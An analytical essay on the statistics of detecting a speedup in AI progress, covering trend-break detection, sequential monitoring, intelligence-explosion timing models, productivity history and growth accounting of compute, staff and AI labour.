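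Each model provides its own estimate of δ, which is its height above the old line divided by t. Early models are nearly worthless for this purpose, because dividing by a small t magnifies the scatter. Doubling t halves the error, so a model released after a year deserves four times the weight of one released after six months. If the observer combines the estimates with these weights, the standard error of the result is σ divided by the square root of the sum of all the t². For evenly spaced releases over T years, that sum is about m · T³/3, so

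standard error = σ · √(3 / (m · T³)).

By convention, an estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true δ were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of success, which statisticians call 80% power, δ has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. That makes z = 2.8 standard errors in all. Setting δ equal to z standard errors and solving for T gives

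T = (3z²σ² / (mδ²))^(1/3).

The time needed to detect a speedup is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of models per year, so halving that time takes eight times as many models a year. A speedup half as large takes about 1.6 times as long to detect.

Scientists in other fields plan their measurements in much the same way. *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends* (Gerrodette, 1987) applies this kind of planning to changes in animal abundance. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) gives a formula for monthly environmental data in which the time needed to detect a trend also depends on σ/δ raised to the power of two thirds.

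### When the answer is months and when it is years

The waits in this table are illustrative calculations with the formula. The scatter and the number of measurements are assumptions, not published estimates.

| Series | Old pace | Scatter (σ) | Measurements a year (m) | Wait for a doubling | Wait for a 20% speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 15 points a year | 2 points | 8 | 4.5 months | 13 months |
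| Logarithm of algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 a year (about 3x) | 1 (a factor of 2.7) | 4 | 1.7 years | 5 years |

A scatter of 2 points is roughly the standard error of Claude Fable 5's ECI score. This is somewhat pessimistic, since recent record-setting models have stayed within about 1.2 points of their trend. For efficiency, we assume that a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of 2.7, which seems fair given how much published estimates disagree.

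The two series differ so much because their scatter is of very different size relative to their normal pace. The capability index has a scatter of two points, or 1.6 months of normal progress, while algorithmic efficiency has a scatter of one log unit, or eleven months. With eight measurements a year, a doubling of the pace shows up within a year if the scatter is less than about seven months of normal progress. For a 20% speedup to show up that soon, the scatter must be less than about six weeks of progress. A doubling therefore shows up within months in a good capability index, but a small speedup, or any speedup measured through algorithmic efficiency, takes at least a year to detect, and more often several.

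The formula gives 2.7 months to detect a doubling when applied to the simulation by Ho and colleagues, which has a scatter of 1.2 points and about fourteen record-setting models a year. This is in line with the two to three months they found. Delays between research and release add to this time.

The shortest wait in the table, four and a half months, is based on only three models, so the formula is only a rough guide there. Because that wait gives an 80% chance of detection, one doubling in five would still be undetected by then.

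### What lengthens the wait

Nobody knows the old trend exactly. An observer has to estimate it from past models, and any error in the estimated slope grows as the observer extends the line into the future. If the earlier record covers L years, with measurements as frequent as afterwards, and the two lines meet at the break, the wait becomes

1/T = 1/T₀ − 1/L,

where T₀ is the wait with a known trend. The ECI's current trend dates from about September 2024, so L is roughly two years. A doubling then takes 5.5 months to detect instead of 4.5, which is hardly a problem. A 20% speedup takes 29 months instead of 13. If the efficiency series were equally short, a doubling would take eleven years and a 20% speedup would never reach the required 80% chance. Waiting makes the new slope more precise but not the old one, and the old one would be too uncertain for the comparison. With ten earlier years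 of efficiency data the two waits would be about 2 and 10 years.

The formula also assumes that each model's error is independent of the last, which is doubtful for AI models. Successive record-setting models may come from the same company and share its strengths on particular benchmarks, and each refit of a capability index shifts many scores together. A run of models above the trend then looks like a steeper trend. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, a correlation of φ between successive errors multiplies the wait by about ((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))^(1/3). In one of their examples, a trend of 5% per decade takes 16.3 years to detect with independent errors and 23.4 years with a correlation of 0.5.

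The correlation is hard to estimate. For an ozone record from Tateno in Japan, the estimated wait is 13.6 years, but if the correlation were estimated from only two years of data, the 95% interval would run from 9 to 20 years. A sudden change of level, such as one caused by a new instrument or a volcanic eruption, can lengthen the wait by 50% or more, because the analyst has to estimate the size of the jump along with the slope. A revised benchmark, or a technique that gives a one-time gain, would cause the same problem in a capability index.

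The observer usually doesn't know when the break happened. The standard solution is to test every possible date and keep the strongest result. But the strongest of many results often looks significant by chance alone, so it has to meet a higher threshold. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives critical values for such a search that are much larger than the usual ones. If the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3 standard errors, for example, the wait grows by about 23%.

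Searching for the date of a break also makes it harder to detect recent breaks, which matter most here. In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, van Norden (2010) notes that these tests are unreliable near the ends of a series, so most analysts don't look for breaks in the first or last 15% of the data. In a series that runs from January 2023 to October 2026, that rules out the last seven months. Other tests check the end of the series by comparing recent forecast errors with earlier ones. They can give a false alarm when the scatter has increased but the trend hasn't changed, so a few unusually good and bad models in a row might set them off.

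When these problems are combined, with a correlation of 0.5, a bar of 3 standard errors and two years of earlier data, the time needed to detect a doubling in the capability index grows from 4.5 months to about a year. For a 20% speedup, it grows from 13 months to around seventy years, so a change that small is undetectable in practice.

### Testing after every release

Analysts test again whenever a new model comes out, rather than only once, at a time chosen in advance, as we have assumed so far. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Successive tests share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it keeps rising as long as testing continues. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the eight tests. This raises the threshold to about 2.7 standard errors and lengthens the wait by about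 18%, but it covers only those eight tests.

Sequential tests are designed for continued monitoring. A well-known one is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which works as follows for a series with a known trend.

1. Measure how far each new record lies above the trend, in standard deviations.
2. Subtract a small allowance, such as 0.5, so that ordinary scatter tends to cancel out.
3. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
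4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Small deviations add up if they persist, even if none is remarkable alone. A low threshold gives early alarms but also many false ones. The table shows this trade-off for the assumed capability index, using a standard approximation for the time between false alarms. The times to a true alarm assume that every model falls exactly on the new trend.

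| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Alarm after a doubling | Alarm after a 20% speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 3 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 5 years | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 42 years | 4.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 5 | 117 years | 6 months | 15 months |

Raising the threshold from its lowest value to its highest makes false alarms about eighty times rarer and delays the true alarm by only three to six months. The right choice depends on what follows an alarm. If an alarm only leads someone to ask AI companies for their internal records, a false alarm every few years does little harm. A government that would respond by restricting training runs would want a higher threshold.

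These figures are optimistic because CUSUM is very sensitive to errors in the assumed trend. If the true slope were 15.5 points a year and the analyst used 15, the average deviation would exceed the allowance after two years. The total would then tend to climb until it triggered a false alarm. Correlated errors also make false alarms more frequent than the table shows.

### The cube-root law

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in their October preprint, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They examine how soon the best-informed observer imaginable could recognise an acceleration from the feedback loop in which better AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

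In their model, progress consists of separate ideas that arrive at random times, and each idea multiplies the quality of AI software by 1 + h. If progress is steady, ideas keep arriving at the same average rate. If the feedback loop is at work, every idea also raises the logarithm of that rate by a fixed amount,

ℓ = ε · ln(1 + h).

Li and colleagues set the feedback strength, ε, at 0.39, based on Chan and colleagues' central estimates for fully automated research.

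The ideal observer sees every idea the moment it arrives. This observer also knows the original rate, knows the exact value of ℓ, and knows that any acceleration began with the first idea. After n ideas the observer decides, once, whether progress is steady or accelerating. To keep the risk of error at 5% in both cases, the observer needs approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

ideas when ℓ is small, with z = 1.645. That comes to 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3).

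This cube-root law has the same form as the waiting-time formula, with ideas in place of years. Setting σ and m to 1, δ to ℓ, and the required number of standard errors to 2 × 1.645 turns the waiting-time formula into the cube-root law. In both, the signal grows in proportion to time or the number of ideas, so the evidence grows with the cube of that quantity.

Li and colleagues also calculate how much time would remain between the decision and the point when progress in their model becomes infinite, assuming that software quality initially doubles about every 4.5 months. The pace in the fourth column follows from their figures.

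| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to the decision | Pace by then, relative to the start | Average time left (5% to 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7x | 10.07 months (9.36 to 10.82) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3x | 5.56 months (4.40 to 6.88) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11x | 1.67 months (0.85 to 2.80) |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | about 90x | 0.28 months (0.08 to 0.64) |

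When progress comes from many small ideas, the observer can compare many waiting times between ideas, and the shortening becomes clear before the pace has doubled. Large jumps provide fewer waiting times to compare. If each idea doubles software quality, the observer needs nine ideas, by which time software is 512 times as good as at the start and most of the acceleration has already happened. If each idea improves software tenfold, only about eight days of the acceleration remain on average by the time the observer can detect it.

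For doubling-sized ideas, Li and colleagues find that a twelve-month response must begin while software still takes at least 5.59 months to double to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. In their example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so even a response launched on the first day would not meet that standard.

An observer who didn't know the original rate would probably need about 1.59 times as many ideas, although Li and colleagues haven't proved this. For doubling-sized ideas, that means about fourteen instead of nine, which would leave roughly two weeks. If the observer doesn't know ℓ either, a test can only rule out accelerations above some stated size, because no fixed number of ideas is enough to distinguish a sufficiently weak acceleration from steady progress.

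It is still unclear how lumpy real progress is. The 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun averaged about 4.6% each, which is towards the favourable end of the table. But a contest record is not the same as a research idea at an AI company, and Li and colleagues concede that h has no direct empirical counterpart.

The paper also presents its figures as illustrations, not forecasts. Its model leaves out compute and data, ideas in it never make anything worse, and the strength of the feedback never changes. In the versions with a deployment delay, any fixed delay removes the point at which progress becomes infinite, although growth still becomes extremely fast. The months remaining are therefore a poor guide to the real world. The number of ideas needed is more instructive, since real observers see only papers and model releases. Within the model, observers with a blurred version of the record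 can never decide earlier than those with the full record.

### How long economists took

Economists have faced this problem with labour productivity, the output per hour of work. In the United States, it grew by an average of close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, about 1.5% from 1973 to 1995, and about 3% again in the following decade. Experts watched the figures closely during both changes.

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the estimates that official bodies and forecasters published at the time. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of long-run productivity growth from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Economists took about five years to recognize the size of the slowdown. Kahn and Rich (2006), in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, report a widespread belief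 that this delay led policymakers to set interest rates too low and so contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed.

The speedup of the mid-1990s took nearly as long to recognise.

| Estimate of long-run growth, published early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
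| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Two years after growth picked up, none of the three estimates was higher than before. They then rose too high, at least at the two official bodies, and fell after the 2001 recession.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule, which moves the estimate 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth figure each year, reproduces the forecasts extremely well. At that rate, closing half of the gap between the estimate and a new trend takes between five and six years. Adjusting this slowly was reasonable because productivity growth varies from year to year by about as much as the trend itself shifts, so a forecaster who reacted faster would often have mistaken noise for a change of trend.

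Better methods could have detected the speedup somewhat sooner. Kahn and Rich combined productivity with pay and consumption per hour of work, which should follow the same long-run trend, and used hours of work to separate out the business cycle. Their model assumes that growth switches between a high state and a low one, and it calculates the probability of each. They dated the speedup to 1997. When they ran the model on the data available each August, it gave a first sign of the change within a year and a clear one within two, whereas most economists accepted the change only during the 2001 recession. An earlier paper, *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003), found that productivity data alone gave a later and less clear signal.

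That result is encouraging for anyone who combines several measures of AI progress, but Kahn and Rich built the model when they already knew that growth had risen. The model did worse later. In 2005 it began to signal a return to low growth, but the signal disappeared when the pay data were revised, and Kahn and Rich called it a false alarm. Van Norden reports that the model's probability that growth was low in early 2006 was well under 10% in September 2006, well over 95% by December 2008, and under 60% by March 2010, so even four years of additional data hadn't settled the question.

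Formal tests have not settled when US productivity growth changed either. According to van Norden, *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) found significant evidence of a mid-1990s speedup, dated between 1994 and 1997 depending on the series, but none of a break in the early 1970s. Another economist argued as late as 2004 that the speedup of 1995–1999 was mostly a recovery from a cyclical low. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), from Australia's central bank, concludes from such reversals that long-run growth changes often, is hard to identify in real time, or both.

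Van Norden simulated how quickly a test designed to find recent breaks in a trend would detect a change in Canadian productivity growth, which averaged 1.4% a year. The test detected a lasting change of 1.4 percentage points, equal in size to a doubling of the growth rate, within two years in slightly more than half of the simulations. For a change half that size, the chance of detection took five years to reach 50%. In real data, evidence of a break often disappeared within about a year as new or revised figures came in.

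A capability index looks much less noisy than this, since a year's progress is several times its scatter, but the comparison depends on whether random deviations persist. The waiting-time formula assumes that they don't, so a model that scores above the trend by chance has no effect on the next one's score. In the productivity model that Edge and colleagues use, a good year raises productivity permanently. Later observations then count no more than earlier ones, and the wait becomes z²σ²/δ² years, where σ is the year-to-year variation in growth. If σ and δ are equal, as they roughly were in the United States, an 80% chance of detection takes nearly eight years and an even chance takes nearly four. Economists needed five years in the 1970s, which is between the two.

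AI progress may well behave the same way, because developers build on whatever worked in the last model. If the gain from one record-setting model to the next varied by about 1.3 points, and that luck carried over to later models, the models would scatter around a fitted line by roughly the 1.2 points seen on the ECI. Thirteen models are too few to tell which description is right. If luck does carry over, a doubling would still take under six months to detect with a known trend and eight records a year, but a 20% speedup would take almost twelve years instead of about one.

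## Separating AI's contribution from compute, staff and new training methods

A trend break alone doesn't show what caused it, because bigger training runs, more researchers, a new training method and AI help with research would all steepen the same trend. These changes also tend to happen together, because a company that raises a lot of money spends it on all of them. The 2024 speedup is a useful example because several analyses found it and it came before AI systems wrote much research code.

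### What sped up in 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two measures it built much as it builds the ECI. One of these two combines several mathematics benchmarks, from competition problems up to FrontierMath, and the other uses only WeirdML V2.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Two others allowed for a change of pace. One was a line with at most one bend, and the other was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The remaining five, which could bend upwards throughout, were a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

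Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts because a more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error in predicting scores over the following six months. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this until it reached the end of the data. It selected the curve with the smallest average error. Epoch AI also dropped observations to see whether this would change which curve was selected, which it describes as an approximate check and not a formal statistical test.

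On every measure except WeirdML, progress from 2023 onwards clearly sped up rather than following a straight line. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held when Epoch AI used the main releases of three companies instead of record-setting models, and when it corrected for how often companies release models, since frequent releases can look like fast progress.

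The forecasts don't establish the shape of the speedup, because on each measure several other accelerating curves also did well. The shape would be a clue to the cause, since a one-time switch to a better training method should produce a new straight line, whereas AI systems that speed up their own improvement should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, as nobody could have drawn the second line in June 2024, when no reasoning model had come out.

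### Why reasoning models get the credit

Ho and colleagues put the bend in the ECI trend in April 2024, but the first reasoning model to set a record on the ECI came out five months later, in September. The gap may arise because their fitted line can change slope but can't jump. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the new line, extended backwards, meets the old one at an earlier date. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of 3.3 points moves the meeting point back by five months. This may not fully explain the gap, because the record-setting models of spring 2024, which weren't reasoning models, had already gained 2.4 points in ten weeks.

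WeirdML provides better evidence. A single straight line gave the best forecasts of its scores, so they showed no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI points out that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, which dominate the three measures that sped up. Progress therefore sped up only where developers had applied the new method, as one would expect if the method was the cause.

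But WeirdML is one exception out of four, and Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The waiting-time formula implies that a change of slope is hard to detect in such a short record, so progress on WeirdML may have sped up undetected. It is also unclear whether models improved faster at work that a program can't grade, such as writing or judging a business plan. Epoch AI would like to add benchmarks outside mathematics and programming, but few benchmarks of any kind cover a wide enough range of models.

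"Reasoning models" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out intermediate steps, and developers let them use much more compute on each question. The extra compute per question is not a gain in algorithmic efficiency, because it is used again every time the model runs. But an analyst who counts only training compute will credit the resulting higher scores to better methods.

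AI help with research was almost certainly not the main cause of the break. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025, nine months after the fitted bend. If the share had been 5%, that code had taken no human time, and coding had been half of all research work, research would have gone about 2.6% faster. The frontier's rate of improvement actually rose by about 95%. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assume that AI systems did no research work before 2025, which they consider very defensible for 2023 and earlier but borderline for 2024.

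A small contribution from AI is harder to rule out, because researchers could also ask chatbots to find bugs or discuss ideas, and the share of code written by AI doesn't measure this help. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, so AI systems produced some of the training material. But that is part of the method and would happen even if people did all the research.

None of this applies to a break in 2026. AI systems now write most of Anthropic's code, while reinforcement learning, compute and staff have all kept growing. AI help might also speed up mathematics and programming first, because automatic checking makes it easier for AI systems to improve methods for those subjects. The contrast with WeirdML was evidence for reinforcement learning in 2024, but in 2026 either reinforcement learning or AI help could then explain it.

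### Adding up the inputs

Economists divide growth among its causes by growth accounting, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI research. Research effort has three inputs: staff (L), experimental compute (E), and AI labour, which they measure by the compute used to run AI systems for research (K). Effort grows at the average of the three growth rates, weighted by each input's share of research spending:

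g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K.

Here g is a growth rate in natural logarithms and S is a share of spending.

Spending shares are useful because a company that spends well moves money between inputs until an extra dollar on any of them brings the same progress. If the company spends twice as much on compute as on staff, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff, so the extra compute must also bring twice the progress. Companies don't always spend well, but their spending shares still show what managers believe each input is worth.

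When progress is steady, the return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of effort, g_A / g_R. Suppose staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5x a year, compute accounts for two thirds and grows 3.3x a year, and AI contributes nothing. Then

g_R = (1/3) · ln 2.5 + (2/3) · ln 3.3 ≈ 0.31 + 0.80 ≈ 1.10.

Efficiency grows 3x a year, which is a log growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. Research input from staff and compute grows at the same rate, so the return to research is 1 and the growth in staff and compute explains all the progress.

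One would estimate AI's contribution by treating the return to research as known, subtracting the contributions of staff and compute, and attributing the rest to AI. The following table applies this method with a return of 1 and efficiency growth of 3x. The last column gives the percentage by which AI appears to raise research effort each year.

| Staff growth a year | Compute growth a year | Effort growth from staff and compute (logs) | Apparent contribution of AI |
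|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 3.3x | 1.10 | 0% |
| 2x | 3.3x | 1.03 | +7% |
| 3x | 3.3x | 1.16 | −6% |
| 2.5x | 2.5x | 0.92 | +20% |
| 2.5x | 4x | 1.23 | −12% |

If AI raised research effort by 10% a year, it would add ln 1.1, or 0.095, to the annual log growth in effort. Changing the assumed growth of staff from 2x to 3x shifts the total by 0.135, and changing the assumed growth of compute from 2.5x to 4x shifts it by 0.31. With this much uncertainty, a modest contribution from AI would be too small to detect.

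### How fast staff and compute grow

All the growth rates in the table are realistic. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff numbers grow 2x a year at OpenAI, 2.4x at Anthropic and 1.4x at Google DeepMind. These estimates use data from market research firms, which often report more employees than the press does. The paper's estimates from Epoch AI's staff data are 1.7x for OpenAI and 3x for Anthropic.

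Total staff is also a poor measure of the number of researchers. In March 2026, Epoch AI found that growth in AI companies' job openings was strongest in technical roles that help clients use AI. If the number of researchers grows more slowly than total staff, using total staff overstates the growth in human research effort and understates AI's contribution.

The 3.3x figure for compute comes from an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, of the world's supply of AI chips. More recently, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. The leading companies' capacity has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly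 4x a year.

Much of this hardware serves customers. Within research and development, companies also use compute to generate artificial training data and to train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Research compute may therefore grow at a different rate from the total.

Company accounts show spending on compute, but the amount of compute this buys depends on prices. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Tripled spending buys 2.3 times the compute if the price of computing rises by 30%, as chip rental prices did in early 2026, and 3.9 times if a dollar buys 30% more computing, the usual yearly improvement in AI chips.

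The division of spending matters much less. Calculations from Epoch AI's data put research compute at 59% of combined spending on research compute and staff at Anthropic (whose staff figure includes some other costs), 72% at the Chinese company Z.ai, and 75% at its competitor MiniMax. Raising the share from 59% to 75% in the example increases the growth of effort only from 1.08 to 1.12, because staff and compute grow at fairly similar rates.

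### Where the accounts mislead

The zero in the table's first row is partly circular, because Cunningham and colleagues obtained their return of 1 from nearly the same growth rates by assuming that AI had contributed little so far. It would be better to estimate the return from years before AI help and apply it to later years. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did a similar calculation for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They put yearly growth at 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency, all in logarithms, with compute at 67% of spending. That gives a return of about 0.96. When they measured effort by the number of published papers instead, their central estimates were above 1.

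A company's accounts also leave out research done elsewhere. The Transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research inside the companies. If so, total research effort has grown more slowly than company accounts imply, and the true return on that effort is higher.

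Errors in measured efficiency are a bigger problem. The best-known estimate is that efficiency improves 3x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. With staff and compute as in the first row, AI would appear to cut research effort by 40% a year at the low end and raise it by 76% at the high end. Algorithmic progress is itself what remains after subtracting training compute, so estimating AI's share requires a second subtraction.

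The method also assumes steady progress, an assumption that a speedup would break. In the earlier table of an invented field, growth in research effort rose from 3x to 4.5x a year, but efficiency grew only 3.6x in the first year after the change. If AI caused the change, it added ln 4.5 − ln 3, or 0.41, to the growth of effort. Someone using the method with an assumed return of 1 would find only ln 3.6 − ln 3, or 0.18, and miss more than half of AI's contribution.

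Despite these problems, the accounts are good enough to reject some large claims. One such claim is that the surge of investment in AI after ChatGPT explains the 2024 break. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew at about 6x a year in 2023. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 that year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. If research compute at the leading companies also grew 6x and their staff 3x, effort would have grown by 1.56 in logarithms, 1.4 times the rate in the example.

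If effort had previously grown at that normal rate and the return is 1, the surge could have made algorithmic progress at most 1.4 times as fast, and only if it had lasted for years. The estimates for the 2024 break imply that progress became 3.0 to 7.6 times as fast. More people and chips therefore directly explain only a small part of the break. They may have helped indirectly, since reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning need a lot of compute.

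In principle, researchers can count AI labour as a separate input instead of inferring it from the growth that other inputs leave unexplained. OpenAI reported that the share of research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months, a logarithmic increase of at least 4.6. This roughly agrees with Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, where spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers doubles about once a month. If AI labour averaged 1% of research spending over those six months, an increase of 4.6 raised research effort by 5%. If it averaged 5%, effort rose by 26%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share.

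Even the true share would probably understate AI's contribution at this stage. The spending rule works only if a company already uses as much AI labour as is worth paying for, and spending that doubles every month suggests that OpenAI is still far from that point. If so, the next dollar spent on agents may bring much more progress than one spent on salaries. Better models also do more work with the same compute, so K has to be adjusted for quality, which nobody can do reliably.

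### Can labour replace compute?

How much progress can be attributed to AI labour also depends on what that labour can achieve without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. A strong response to the price suggests that each input can do much of the other's work. An elasticity above 1 means that labour and compute can largely replace each other, while an elasticity of 0 means that research needs them in fixed proportions.

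Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies bought much more of it per employee. Those changes alone imply an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, so limited compute shouldn't slow AI researchers much. But models also grew, and a researcher may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

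The data aren't sufficient to choose between the two results. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, so this assumption makes the number constant. The data then provide little evidence about how companies vary their experiments, and Whitfill and Wu concede that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also questionable, because if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the answer.

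If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is near 0, dividing the credit between them may not make sense. Suppose research needs one unit of compute for every unit of labour. Doubling labour with AI achieves nothing alone, and neither does doubling compute, but doing both doubles research effort. AI could be credited with all of that gain if its labour is added last, or none of it if compute is added last. If the elasticity is near 2.58, AI labour has a separate effect that an experiment could measure.

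### Experiments and comparisons

Ho and Whitfill, like Cunningham and colleagues, suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. Randomizing AI access as well would create four groups: small and large budgets, each with and without AI. Comparing groups with the same budget would give the effect of AI at fixed compute, and comparing that effect between the small and large budgets would show whether a shortage of compute limits it.

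METR has tried parts of this at small scale. Its agents in the NanoGPT speedrun worked on fixed hardware, and its pilot with older and newer models kept the training task the same. Such trials rule out bigger training runs as an explanation, but they can't show whether the discoveries would help a large model. Ho and Whitfill note that testing this at full scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. They also doubt that experiments will fully settle the question.

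Another approach is to compare groups that use AI to different degrees. If AI causes a speedup, heavy users should speed up more than light users, while anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. Scientific fields differ in how much they use AI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 17% of biology preprints acknowledged the use of language models. But fields also differ in how readily authors admit to using AI, and a method that suits mathematics may not suit biology.

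Comparing AI companies is harder still, because the companies that use AI most also tend to buy the most chips and hire the most people, so a difference in their progress could come from any of the three. Also, if one company finds a better training method with AI help and a competitor copies it, both speed up, and the difference between them understates AI's contribution.

A company could avoid both problems by giving a new model to a random half of its research teams a few months before the rest. All the teams would share the same budget rules and training methods, and all would eventually get the model, so the company would lose little by running the trial.

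If the output of similar teams typically varies by a factor of about 1.65 (0.5 in natural logarithms), such a trial would need about 60 teams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 29% increase in output. A large AI company might manage that. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 430 teams in each half. Measuring each team before and after the change would reduce these numbers, but copying between teams would raise them.

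Taking AI tools away is the most direct test of their total effect. METR did this for individual tasks in its trials with open-source developers, but it measured the time people spent on them, not the progress of a field.

Withdrawing AI access for longer at an AI company would measure something closer to research output, but the result could overstate or understate AI's contribution. Teams that have organised their work around agents would do worse without them than if agents had never existed, which would inflate the estimate. They would also keep using the code and experimental tools that AI systems had already built, which would lower it. Both distortions would fade as the trial went on.

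## What paper counts and release frequency can show

Anyone can count papers and model releases, whereas few organisations will take AI tools away from their researchers for months to measure the effect. The counts also go back many years and don't depend on how a company rates its own productivity. But papers and releases vary in how much progress they represent, so twice as many papers could contain twice as many discoveries, or the same discoveries split into smaller pieces.

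### How fast the number of papers has grown

arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, counts them by subject and month. Its *Article statistics for 2011* give 7,886 computer science papers, its *Article statistics for 2022* 70,084, and its *Article statistics for 2025* 136,823, or about 375 a day. That one year of computer science equals nearly 5% of everything researchers in all subjects have posted since 1991, a total that *Monthly Submissions* (2026) puts at 2.98 million in March 2026.

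AI researchers also submit much of their work to a few large conferences. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives that conference's growth since 2020. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, had 7,243 submissions in 2024, according to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An unofficial forum post, *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* by a user called root, gives 19,797 for 2026. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) gives the figures for CVPR, a computer vision conference.

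| Series | Period | First count | Last count | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv computer science | 2011–2022 | 7,886 | 70,084 | 22% |
| arXiv computer science | 2022–2025 | 70,084 | 136,823 | 25% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2020–2025 | 9,467 | 21,575 | 18% |
| ICLR submissions | 2024–2026 | 7,243 | 19,797 | 65% |
| CVPR submissions | 2025–2026 | about 13,000 | 16,092 | 24% |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly all of that year's papers predate it. If the number of computer science papers submitted to arXiv each year had kept growing at its earlier average of 22%, it would have reached about 127,000 in 2025. The actual number was only 8% higher. Averages over such long periods can hide shorter-term changes, but the growth rate clearly didn't double.

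The content of papers hasn't changed abruptly either. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examines about 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. It covers their language, topic diversity, how closely papers connect to one another, and how researchers collaborate. Many established trends continued after 2022.

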